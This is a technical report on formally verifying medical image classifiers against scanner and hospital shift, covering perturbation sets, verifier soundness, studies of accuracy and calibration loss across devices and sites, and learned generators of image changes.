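# Formal verification of medical image classifiers under changes of scanner and hospital

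## What a change of scanner or hospital is, and what a verifier proves

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image of a patient or a patient's tissue to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and can lose accuracy on images from a scanner or hospital that supplied none of those examples. One response is formal verification, which *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) defines as any rigorous mathematical method for reasoning logically about a system's behaviour and giving guarantees against specified properties. For a medical classifier, the aim is to prove that the answer stays correct for every version of an image that a different device might have produced, whereas testing checks only some of those versions.

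A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, with one or more for each pixel. The network computes a score for each of k categories, f₁(x), …, f_k(x), and its answer is the category with the highest score. The margin is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories, so a positive margin means the answer is correct. The classifier doesn't take into account where the numbers came from. When a new device shifts them, the scores shift too, and the answer changes if a different category then has the highest score.

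### How devices alter an image

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners measure physical signals, and software reconstructs an image from them (Wang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Computing for Medical Image Acquisition and Reconstruction*). In CT, a beam of N photons enters the body and about N·e^(−A) come out, where A is the total attenuation along the beam's path. The scanner records how many come out at each of roughly a thousand angles and solves for the attenuation at each point. Operators choose the tube voltage and current, which affect noise and contrast, and a reconstruction kernel, a filter that controls how sharp the image looks. Smooth kernels can remove useful detail and sharp ones add noise, according to *Can CT Image Reconstruction Parameters Impact the Predictive Value of Radiomics Features*. Plain X-ray images similarly depend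 on the beam's energy spectrum, dose and angle.

The brightness of an MRI image depends heavily on the scanner. A magnet aligns hydrogen nuclei in the body, a radio pulse tips them over, and receiver coils pick up the signal they give off as they realign. Each coil is most sensitive to the anatomy nearest to it, so the same tissue produces different intensities in different coils. This unevenness is one cause of the bias field, a smooth variation of brightness across the image. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) puts the bias field's usual size at 10–20% and simulates it by multiplying the brightness x(p) at each point p by 1 − s·B(p), where B is a smooth pattern with values between 0 and 1 and s is the largest drop. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) notes that echo time, repetition time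 and flip angle (the timing and strength of the radio pulses) change the contrast between one tissue and another. A brightness formula cannot reproduce that change. The paper adds that manufacturers apply proprietary post-processing whose effects outsiders do not know, which makes the change of scanner hard to describe mathematically.

Slide scanners photograph a thin, stained slice of tissue through magnifying optics. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* describes three scanners, one with warm tones and saturated dark regions, one with cold tones, and one with neutral colour but a noisier background. Each scanner was in a different hospital, so local staining could have caused part of the difference. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, separated the two causes. For each of 14 tumour types, they cut serial sections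 from a single block of tissue, sent them to 30 hospital laboratories for staining, and scanned the returned slides on three devices. Differences between laboratories on one scanner reflect mainly the stain, while the three scans of one slide differ only by scanner. Images of the same patient, slide or test object from two or more devices are called paired scans, and they are the most direct evidence of how a device affects an image.

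### Acquisition shift and site shift

Acquisition shift is a change in images caused by the device or its settings, while the patient and the correct label stay the same. The staining protocol can count as one of these settings because, although staining happens before the slide is scanned, it doesn't change the patient or the diagnosis either. Site shift covers everything that differs between two hospitals: acquisition, patients, disease frequency and labelling practice.

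The machine-learning literature often uses broader categories. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for instance, groups differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations as "covariate shift", meaning any change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label intact. This category is too coarse for verification. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish five kinds of change by adding a variable that is not directly observed, the patient's true anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly.

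| Kind of change | What differs between hospitals | Example | Same patient, same label, changed image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | the image, given the anatomy | scanner, resolution, protocol | yes |
| Population | the anatomy | age, sex, genetics | no: different patients |
| Prevalence | the frequency of each label | more healthy people in a screening clinic | no: a different mix of patients |
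| Manifestation | the anatomy, given the disease | a disease that looks different in another region | no: different patients |
| Annotation | the label, given the image | a different grading scale | no: a different label |

In practice, these kinds of shift occur together. Castro and colleagues give the example of a network trained on research brain scans from a 3-tesla magnet, mostly of older people, and then used clinically on younger patients scanned with 1.5-tesla machines. The weaker magnet causes an acquisition shift, and the younger patients cause a population shift because their brains differ in size and they have a different mix of tumours.

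Moving a classifier to another hospital can make its positive answers less reliable without changing any image or the classifier's answer to it, because the disease may be rarer there. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, nine out of ten positive answers are right. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, it flags 9 of the 10 ill people in every thousand and also 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so about one positive answer in twelve is right. A proof that the classifier's answer to each image is stable would still hold. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that even the rule of taking the highest score assumes a certain disease frequency, because it relies on calibrated scores.

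Whether the correct label stays unchanged also depends on where the label comes from. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether someone could have changed the label by digitally editing the image before it was labelled. Editing the image could not change a biopsy result, so a label based on a biopsy stays correct under any change of scanner. If the label records what a radiologist saw in the image, enough blur or noise might have led the radiologist to a different label, so it is safe to assume that the label stays fixed only for moderate changes.

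### What a verifier checks

A verifier checks all the changed images at once, so it needs an exact description of them. The perturbation set S(x) contains the changed versions of image x for which the classifier must give the same answer as for x. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe it informally as the examples that count as equivalent to x. A simple perturbation set allows each pixel's value to change by at most ε. The set can also be defined by a formula, such as the one for the bias field, which has the field's strength and shape as its controls. Where no formula is available, Wong and Kolter train a generator on pairs of original and changed images. The generator is a neural network that turns an image and a few control numbers, called the latent code, into a changed image. The learned perturbation set contains every image the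 generator can produce from x with a latent code within a fixed distance of zero.

The specification is the statement the verifier has to prove. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), the specification is that the classifier outputs y, the correct label of x, for every x′ in the set S(x).

A small example shows why tests cannot establish this. Take one image and one brightness control t that moves continuously from 0 to 99. Someone tries the 100 whole-number settings, and the network passes every time with a margin of exactly 1. Its margin might nonetheless follow the formula

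m(t) = 1 − 10·[r(t − 41.3) − 2r(t − 41.5) + r(t − 41.7)],

where r(u) equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The function r is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks, and three of them are enough to produce this curve. The bracket is zero at every whole number. At t = 41.5 it reaches 0.2, which brings the margin down to −1. The network misclassifies the image at every setting between 41.4 and 41.6, and none of the 100 tests falls there. Steps of 0.1 would catch this dip but could miss one a hundred times narrower.

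Tests at separate values of t prove a result for the values between them only if something limits how the margin can change there. If the margin could never change by more than 1 per unit of t, a margin of 1 at each whole number would guarantee a margin of at least 0.5 everywhere else. In the example, the margin changes by up to 10 per unit, so the same tests don't guarantee that it stays positive between whole numbers.

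Verifiers compute such limits from the network's weights. Exact reasoning about a large network takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers work on an abstraction, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the real network and some extra ones. The crudest kind computes a lowest and highest value for each unit separately. For every t from 42 to 99, the true margin is 1. Over that range, the three units can take values from 0.7 to 57.7, from 0.5 to 57.5 and from 0.3 to 57.3. Treating the units as independent allows the bracket to be as large as 114 and the margin as low as −1,139. No single brightness setting produces that combination, because all three units receive the same t. A violation like this one, which exists only in the abstraction, is called a spurious counterexample, and some verifiers respond by tightening the abstraction where it appeared.

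A verifier's answer takes one of three forms. At the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on, each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and can earn points in two ways: by correctly reporting the property as proved, or by producing a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the real network on it. An answer of "unknown" earns nothing, and neither does a timeout or a crash, while an incorrect result costs the tool 150 points. The brightness example can yield all three:

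- From t = 0 to t = 41 all three units are zero, and even the crude bounds give "proved".
- From 0 to 99 the setting t = 41.5 is a counterexample.
- From 42 to 99 the property is true, but the crude bounds return "unknown".

If t = 0 is the original image, a verifier can prove the property for changes up to just under 41.4. The certified radius of that image is the size of the largest change for which a proof exists.

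A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. A safety claim depends on soundness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program that answered "proved" whenever a search for errors found none would never miss a true property. But that program would also have approved the network with the dip at 41.5. Completeness is possible for ReLU networks through branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains why this works: the cases together cover everything, a case becomes linear once it fixes every ReLU as on or off, and a network has finitely many ReLUs. There can still be far more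 cases than any time limit allows, so complete tools also return "unknown".

### Three gaps between a proof and a safe classifier

A correct proof about a medical classifier can still provide little evidence about how it will perform on the next patient. There are three gaps between the proof and that performance, and evidence that narrows one may not narrow the others.

Any property proved for a sound abstraction also holds for the network, but a failure found in the abstraction may not occur in the network. A loose abstraction can therefore prevent a verifier from proving a true property, but not lead it to prove a false one. However, this guarantee may not hold for the deployed network, because verifiers generally assume exact real numbers, while the hospital's computer rounds, and the result of rounding depends on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ +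 1 − 2⁵³. In standard double precision, the result is 0 if the addition is done first, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded down to 2⁵³, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. They prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and unsound for the deployed one. They demonstrate this on networks they built to exploit the difference, so their work doesn't show how often the failure affects ordinary networks.

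The proof holds only for the images in S(x). If the set is too small, it leaves out the image that the other scanner would have made. For example, a set with a single brightness control contains no bias fields, because a bias field brightens one side of the image more than the other. If the set is too large, the verifier may return an unrealistic counterexample, an image that the network misclassifies but that no scanner would produce from that patient. Wu and colleagues concede that, with a learned set, the guarantee is only as good as the generator.

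Wong and Kolter offer a way to measure the first of these faults. Given a real pair, the original x and its changed version x̃, they ask whether S(x) contains an image within a distance δ of x̃. They call this the necessary subset property. It is a sensible check, and it needs paired scans. However, passing it doesn't mean that x̃ itself is in S(x). The proof covers the nearby image in the set, but it does not strictly cover the real scan unless δ is zero or the verifier also allows for the remaining difference.

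A specification concerns one image with a known label. A typical verification benchmark might contain 100 images, and 100 successful proofs imply nothing about the 101st image. Extending the results to future patients takes a statistical argument, which usually assumes that the checked and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that they could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. This assumption is most doubtful at a new hospital, because site shift also includes differences in patients, disease frequencies and labels. Running the verifier on each new patient's image avoids only part of the problem. The correct label is not yet known, so the verifier can prove that the classifier would give the same answer on every scanner in the set, but not that the answer is correct.

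## Observed performance of classifiers on new scanners and at new hospitals

Researchers measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on a new device or at a new hospital by comparing its results there with its results on images from the original source. Many report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Within one hospital, the AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is. It can still fall because the device, the patients or the labels differ, and only the design of the study can separate these causes. Scanning the same patients on both devices would separate them best, but the studies below compare different patients on different devices.

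### Training on one manufacturer and testing on another

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of manufacturers. They split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer and trained a separate network on two thirds of the patients in each part. They tested every network on held-out patients from its own manufacturer and from the other one, and repeated this ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average change in AUC from a network's own manufacturer to the other one.

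| Images | Task | Change in AUC, by training manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | tumour in the slice | Siemens −0.286; others −0.035 |
| Breast MRI | cancer stage above 2 | GE −0.072; Siemens +0.005 |
| Chest X-ray | enlarged heart | maker "3" −0.018; maker "5" −0.116 |
| Kidney CT | tumour in the slice | non-Siemens −0.056 |
| Lung CT | highly malignant nodule | GE −0.032; others −0.048 |
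| Head and neck CT | tumour in the slice | GE −0.018; others −0.015 |
| Throat CT | papillomavirus status of the tumour | GE +0.002; Toshiba +0.013 |

The average loss was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that the loss was smallest for CT because its settings are more standardised, but they did not vary the settings to test this hypothesis. The ranking also rests on little data. The X-ray average comes from one dataset, and without the Siemens prostate result the average MRI loss would be 0.034, not far from CT's 0.02.

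The prostate network trained on Siemens scans scored 0.791 on Siemens scans and 0.505 on the other manufacturers' scans, which is close to guessing. But the network trained on the other manufacturers' scans reached only 0.692 on those same test images. The Siemens-trained network scored 0.187 below that, and the remaining 0.099 of its 0.286 drop may reflect harder cases or poorer training data. The prostate scans also came from three Dutch centres, so some of the apparent effect of manufacturer may be an effect of hospital. This problem is smaller for the breast scans, which came from a single institution. The prostate result is also in doubt because the paper's appendix describes the Siemens-trained network as the one that transferred well.

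Two details of the experiment are relevant to what a verifier should check. Guo and colleagues rescaled all images to a standard brightness distribution before training. If they rescaled each image separately, this would have cancelled any uniform change in brightness or contrast, so the remaining performance losses must have had another cause. Adding random noise to the training images of three datasets, at ten strengths, never improved the AUC on the other scanner. Adding images from the other scanner to the training set helped for MRI but made little difference for CT.

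*Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) reports a similar result on brightness, though for networks that outline a heart chamber on ultrasound rather than for classifiers. Rescaling brightness and contrast made little difference to how well image properties predicted the loss on a new source. Images from GE machines did not form one group, and those in one dataset stood apart mainly because of the dataset. This finding is tentative because manufacturer information was available for only three datasets, but it suggests that some differences between manufacturers may not be caused by the machines.

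### Hospitals with different disease frequencies

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. A classifier trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while one trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Both scored somewhat lower in Indiana than at the hospital that supplied their training images, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to establish that performance had dropped.

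A network trained on images from both hospitals seemed much better, with an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images. On each hospital's images separately, however, it scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. Its higher pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so about nine in ten of the pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with two in ten of those without. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

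Zech and colleagues then tested the effect of disease frequency by resampling. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied the rate at each hospital. With 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The training images came from the same two hospitals in both cases, so a change of scanner cannot explain the difference. The Indiana estimates are imprecise, but the gap between the pooled and Indiana AUCs under the uneven split is too large to be due to chance.

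Even within one hospital, the type of scanner can be correlated with how many patients have a disease. Mount Sinai used portable X-ray machines from Konica Minolta in its inpatient wards and from Fujifilm in its emergency department. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones. Labels also differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a program that read the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

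Disease frequency can also make a classifier appear to fail because of how a score is calculated. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on chest CT scans from four centres and tested it on further scans from the same centres. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 score combines the share of its scans that the classifier found with the share of scans assigned to it that belonged there. Their best network scored between 0.92 and 0.98 at three centres and 0.489 at the fourth, where none of the 45 test scans showed COVID-19. A category without cases contributes zero to the average, so the highest possible score there was 0.5, and a score of 0.489 corresponds to classifying 43 of the 45 scans correctly.

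### Matching patients between scanner groups

One remedy is to compare only patients who match on the factors that make a case hard. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, did this for lesion size. They tested eight methods that learn from healthy brain MRI and mark each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a new scan as normal or abnormal. These methods locate disease rather than classify whole images, but the same comparison can be made for classifiers. The test used scans of stroke patients: 262 from scanners that had also supplied training data, 227 from other scanners, and 166 from scanners they could not identify. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the marked region and the true lesion, divided by the sum of their sizes.

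The best method, Disyre, scored 0.432 on the familiar scanners, 0.384 on the new ones and 0.191 on the unidentified ones. The unidentified group contained mostly small lesions, which are harder to find on any scanner, so its low score is not clear evidence of a severe scanner effect.

Frotscher and colleagues therefore sorted the patients into four groups by total lesion volume and compared scanners within each group. In the group with the largest volumes (79 patients on familiar scanners and 77 on new ones), three of the eight methods did significantly worse on the new scanners. The difference shrank for smaller lesions. In a joint analysis, lesion size affected all eight methods, while the scanner group affected only Disyre and ANDi. The scanner therefore does affect some methods, but an unmatched comparison could have given an estimate of the effect several times too large. The matching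 is still coarse because the top group has no upper limit on lesion size and the design does not match patients by age or sex.

These methods all produced more false alarms in older people and in men when tested on 725 healthy people scanned on the same scanner. On one type of scan, FAE wrongly marked 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women. A hospital with older patients would therefore see more false alarms even if it used the same scanner.

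### Microscopes and retinal cameras

The largest losses come from studies where nearly everything changes at once. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 encoders (large pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features). They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top to sort white blood cells into five types, using 10,298 images from one public dataset. Macro-F1 was between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from that dataset. It was 34–72% lower on three other datasets, which were made with different microscopes and, in one case, a smartphone.

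Encoders that scored high on the home dataset did not necessarily transfer well. DinoBloom-L, a blood-cell model, scored highest on the home dataset (0.997) but came tenth of 15 on the hardest dataset (0.552). RedDino, another blood-cell model, scored 0.994 on the home dataset and 0.704 on the hardest. Outside the home dataset, two versions of DinoBloom recognised only 16–20% of lymphocytes and classified most of the rest as neutrophils, while a general-purpose encoder recognised 82%.

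Sharma and Tapadiva call the change acquisition shift, but in this report's terms it is site shift, because the datasets also differ in laboratory, preparation and patients. The home scores may also be inflated, because patient identities were not consistently available and cells from one patient could appear in both the training and the test images. The study tested one possible cause directly, by altering the stain colours artificially. DinoBloom's results held up under these changes, but it failed on real images from another microscope. Even a correct proof that its answers stay the same under the artificial stain changes would not have predicted this failure.

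A similar difficulty affects *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026), which tests a classifier that recognises how a laboratory preserved a tissue sample. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from a Leica scanner at the training hospital, 81% on slides from another Leica model, 56% on Philips slides and 50% on 3DHISTECH slides. The paper attributes these differences to the scanners, but the Philips slides came from one hospital and the 3DHISTECH slides from another, so local tissue preparation could also explain them. The AUC was still 0.72 on both the Philips and 3DHISTECH slides, so the classifier's scores kept some useful information, and part of the loss in accuracy came from a cut-off that no longer suited them.

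Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, reduced other differences between the images by using a single Brazilian dataset of 8,524 patients, whose retinal photographs came from two camera models. Classifiers trained on Canon images had about the same AUC for diabetic retinopathy on Canon and Nikon images (0.940 and 0.946). For retinal damage from high blood pressure, AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.690, and for haemorrhage it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, although the haemorrhage estimates are very uncertain. The change also depended on the classifier. In grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, agreement with specialists fell from 0.692 to 0.527 for a method based on decision trees, but rose from 0.662 to 0.716 for a support vector machine using features from the same encoder.

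Specialists also judged 18.6% of Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of Canon images, mostly because they did not cover the required part of the retina. Tang could not separate this difference from the others between the cameras.

### Confidence on new devices

A classifier can also become wrong about how reliable it is. It is well calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 80% confidence, about 80% of the answers are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N cases into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

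ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N)·|accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of cases in group m.

In the blood-cell study, the average ECE rose from 0.004 on the home dataset to 0.35 on the other datasets. Sharma and Tapadiva tried to reduce it with temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. Choosing the constant on the home dataset lowered the error only to 0.32, while choosing it with labels from the new dataset lowered it to 0.07.

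Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared such repairs across 420 networks and eight datasets, with designs that separate the causes to different degrees:

- For mammograms, they trained on one scanner model to grade breast density and tested on five other models and on a different image type from the original machine. They classify this as a change of scanner only, though the split does not match the women in each group.
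- For retinal photographs, they trained on American images and tested on French and Indian ones, which changes the equipment, the population and the frequency of disease.
- For chest X-rays, they trained on one American collection and tested on 25,000 images from another, with the same mixture of causes.

Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated on the shifted images, and so were ensembles, which average several networks. For single networks, it also helped to add unrelated photographs of textures, labelled as equally likely to be any category, to the data used for calibration. However, this often made calibration worse on unshifted images, and it tended to worsen the calibration of ensembles. Pretraining and ensembling helped both where only the scanner changed and where several causes were mixed, so we can't tell from their success which cause was responsible.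 *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that accuracy also suffers on the same collection of mammograms, with substantial losses of AUC that vary from scanner to scanner.

A specification about the classifier's answer does not constrain calibration. Dividing every score by the same positive constant leaves the highest score highest, so the answer never changes. Any proof about the answers of the blood-cell classifiers would therefore hold equally for the version with a calibration error of 0.35 and the one with 0.07. A verifier could also bound the confidence for one patient's image, but this would not establish calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy over many patients.

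### Which losses an image-change specification can address

The kind of specification defined earlier can address a loss of performance only if the loss would also occur when one patient had the same examination on two devices. Some of the MRI losses probably meet this condition. If Guo and colleagues are right that differences in scanner settings caused them, the perturbation set must include changes in the contrast between tissues as well as in brightness. For blood cells, the set would have to combine changes in stain, optics and camera, because altering the stain alone did not reproduce the failure.

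Verification could also address part of the pneumonia problem, although that problem began with disease frequency. The network could use the hospital's signature only because it was in the image. At some hospitals the signature included a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, and Mount Sinai stored its emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. A perturbation set could contain the same chest with another hospital's marker or with the grey scale reversed, and a network that relied on those features would fail the check. Removing the marker would not be enough. The set would have to reproduce the other hospital's whole imaging process, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

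Cropping of the retinal photographs is easy to include in a perturbation set, but a crop may remove the only haemorrhage. The patient's diagnosis is then unchanged, but the image no longer supports it, so requiring the same answer from the classifier would be unreasonable. The practical remedy is to reject the photograph and take another. A classifier that already misses a lesion on the original scanner fails the specification before any change is made, because the perturbation set normally includes the original image.

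No such specification covers performance losses caused by different patients or labels, such as the extra false alarms in older people's brain scans or any errors from one hospital counting "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia. Detecting these losses requires labelled cases from the new hospital. A lack of such cases also limits statistical methods such as conformal prediction, which attach an error rate to a classifier's answers.

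## Theory: describing an acquisition change as a set of images

A proof about acquisition shift is only as useful as its perturbation set S(x). The set can come from a separate limit on each pixel, a formula with a few parameters that change all pixels together, or a generator trained on examples.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) uses one notation that fits pixel limits, formulas and generators. A function G takes the image x and a list of control numbers c, and S(x) contains G(x, c) for every allowed c. Pixel limits are the special case G(x, c) = x + c, with one control per pixel. A formula or a generator usually has far fewer controls than the image has pixels, so its images form a thin surface in the space of all possible images. This excludes many unrealistic images, but the set can also easily miss a real one.

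### Pixel limits and formulas

An image has four pixels, with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A toy classifier multiplies these values by the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 and adds the results to get a score. It outputs "healthy" if the score is below −0.3 and "tumour" otherwise. The correct output for this patient is "healthy".

| Change | Pixels | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
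| none | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | −0.40 | healthy |
| brightness offset of 0.05 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 | −0.40 | healthy |
| independent changes of 0.05 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75 | −0.20 | tumour |
| white haze of strength 0.2 | 0.36, 0.52, 0.68, 0.84 | −0.32 | healthy |

A linear classifier scores a four-pixel image using the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and each pixel's brightness can change by at most 0.05. A shared brightness offset b changes the score by b − b + b − b = 0. Independent changes can raise the first and third pixels and lower the other two, which changes the score by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. For any weights w₁, …, wₙ and a maximum brightness change ε, the score can change by at most ε·|w₁ + … + wₙ| under a shared offset and by at most ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) under independent changes. The two bounds are equal only if no two weights have opposite signs. Real image classifiers have many weights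 of both signs, because they detect edges and textures by comparing neighbouring pixels.

Every image with a shared offset of at most 0.05 also respects a pixel limit of 0.05. The brightness set therefore lies inside the pixel-limit set with the same bound, so it cannot contain more true counterexamples. A proof for the pixel limits also covers the brightness offsets, but a counterexample within the pixel limits may not be a brightness offset. The third image in the table is not spurious, because the classifier misclassifies it, but it is unrealistic if the two devices differ only in brightness.

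A verifier benefits from the smaller set only if it keeps track of the shared offset. If it first records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the brightness set, it ends up with the pixel-limit set again and can no longer prove the property. The solution is to make the offset the verifier's input and add the formula as an extra layer in front of the classifier. The same method works for the MRI bias field.

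Pixel limits become useless for large changes. A limit of 0.3 around the four-pixel image allows 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, a uniform grey. If a patient with a tumour had the image 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, the same limit around that image would also allow the grey image. No classifier could satisfy both specifications, because it would have to give the grey image two different answers.

A formula can describe large changes without this problem. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for haze, contrast and blur in photographs. Haze of strength h and colour C turns a pixel value v into (1 − h)v + hC. With white haze (C = 1), the score of the four-pixel image is −0.4(1 − h), so the answer stays "healthy" for any strength below 0.25. At a strength of 0.25, the darkest pixel has changed by 0.2, which is eight times the certified radius of 0.025 for independent pixel changes.

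For a given photograph, v and C are constants, so each pixel depends linearly on h. Paterson and colleagues could therefore describe haze exactly to a verifier, using one bounded variable and one linear equation per pixel value. They checked two small traffic-sign networks on 30 images. On one image, the first network failed at a pixel change of 0.002 and the second at 0.006, but the first withstood haze up to a strength of 0.623 and the second only up to 0.525. On another image, both failed at a pixel change of 0.002, while their haze thresholds were 0.451 and 0.225. Robustness to pixel changes therefore does not reliably predict even which of two networks copes better with haze.

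For all 30 images, ordinary testing at selected haze strengths found the same thresholds as the verifier. With a single control, the proof added only certainty about the strengths between those tested.

### A generator in place of a formula

For changes that have no known formula, such as a manufacturer's proprietary post-processing, Wong and Kolter use a learned perturbation set. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, it is

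S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

The latent code z is a list of k numbers. The radius δ limits its length ‖z‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. Here δ no longer means a distance between images, which is written β below. Two further networks adapt the code to the image. The first gives μ(x), the typical code for a changed version of x, and the second gives σ(x), the usual spread of each number in that code. Setting z = 0 therefore produces a typical changed image, which need not be x itself, so the original image may need a separate check.

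For one patient, x, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants and only z varies. Feeding the generator's output into the classifier f gives a single network whose input is the code:

Q(z) = f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))).

The problem is now to check codes instead of images, by determining whether the correct category has the highest score in Q(z) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ. This has the same form as a pixel-limit problem, with the code in place of the pixel changes. Wu and colleagues use codes of eight numbers for images with 784 or 3,072 values. The smaller input does not make the problem easy, because the verifier must also compute bounds through the generator's layers, and any looseness there carries over into the classifier's bounds.

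The networks μ, σ and G come from a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns from pairs of an original image x and its changed version x̃. During training, a network called the encoder receives both images and outputs a normal distribution over the codes that could describe the change between them. The prior network receives only x and outputs a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The generator receives x and a code drawn from the encoder's distribution, and its output should match x̃. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

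½·(average squared distance from the generated image to x̃) + KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior distribution).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. This term pulls the codes of real changes towards the region to which the prior network gives high probability. Without it, the encoder could place the codes anywhere. This matters because S(x) has to be built around the prior, since a new patient has been scanned on only one device and there is no x̃ to give the encoder.

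This method needs paired scans, but perhaps not many per patient. In one test, Wong and Kolter rotated, resized and moved handwritten digits. A generator trained on one changed version of each digit approximated new examples about as well as one trained on an unlimited number, with errors of 0.10 and 0.11 respectively, though it had 59,000 different digits to learn from. When two scanners image the same patient, neither scan is naturally the "original". The same is true of photographs of one scene under 25 kinds of lighting, and Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of those.

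### What training guarantees about the real image

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained generator can come close to the real changed image with a fairly short code. Take one pair, x and x̃. Suppose that the average squared distance between x̃ and the generated images is at most D, and that the KL divergence for the i-th number of the code is at most Kᵢ/2. Choose a fraction q between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius that contains a fraction q of a standard normal distribution in k dimensions. Then there is a code z with

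‖z‖ ≤ B·r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

whose generated image lies within a distance √(D/q) of x̃. The factor B depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach zero.

The proof first shows that there is a good code close to the encoder's mean. If the squared distance averages at most D over the encoder's distribution, it must be D/q or less somewhere in the central region that holds a fraction q of the probability, because otherwise that region alone would raise the average above D. The proof then bounds this code's distance from the prior's mean. The KL divergence limits how much wider the encoder's distribution can be than the prior (the factor B) and how far apart their means can be (the square root). By the triangle inequality, the bound is the sum of these two contributions.

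Wu and colleagues restate the result with two constants: with high probability, a real changed image lies within β of a generated image whose code has length at most α. In the terms above, α = B·r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ) and β = √(D/q). The theorem itself involves no probability, but it assumes that D and the Kᵢ hold for the pair in question. Training makes these quantities small on average over the training pairs. Whether they are also small for a new patient can only be tested statistically, on held-out pairs.

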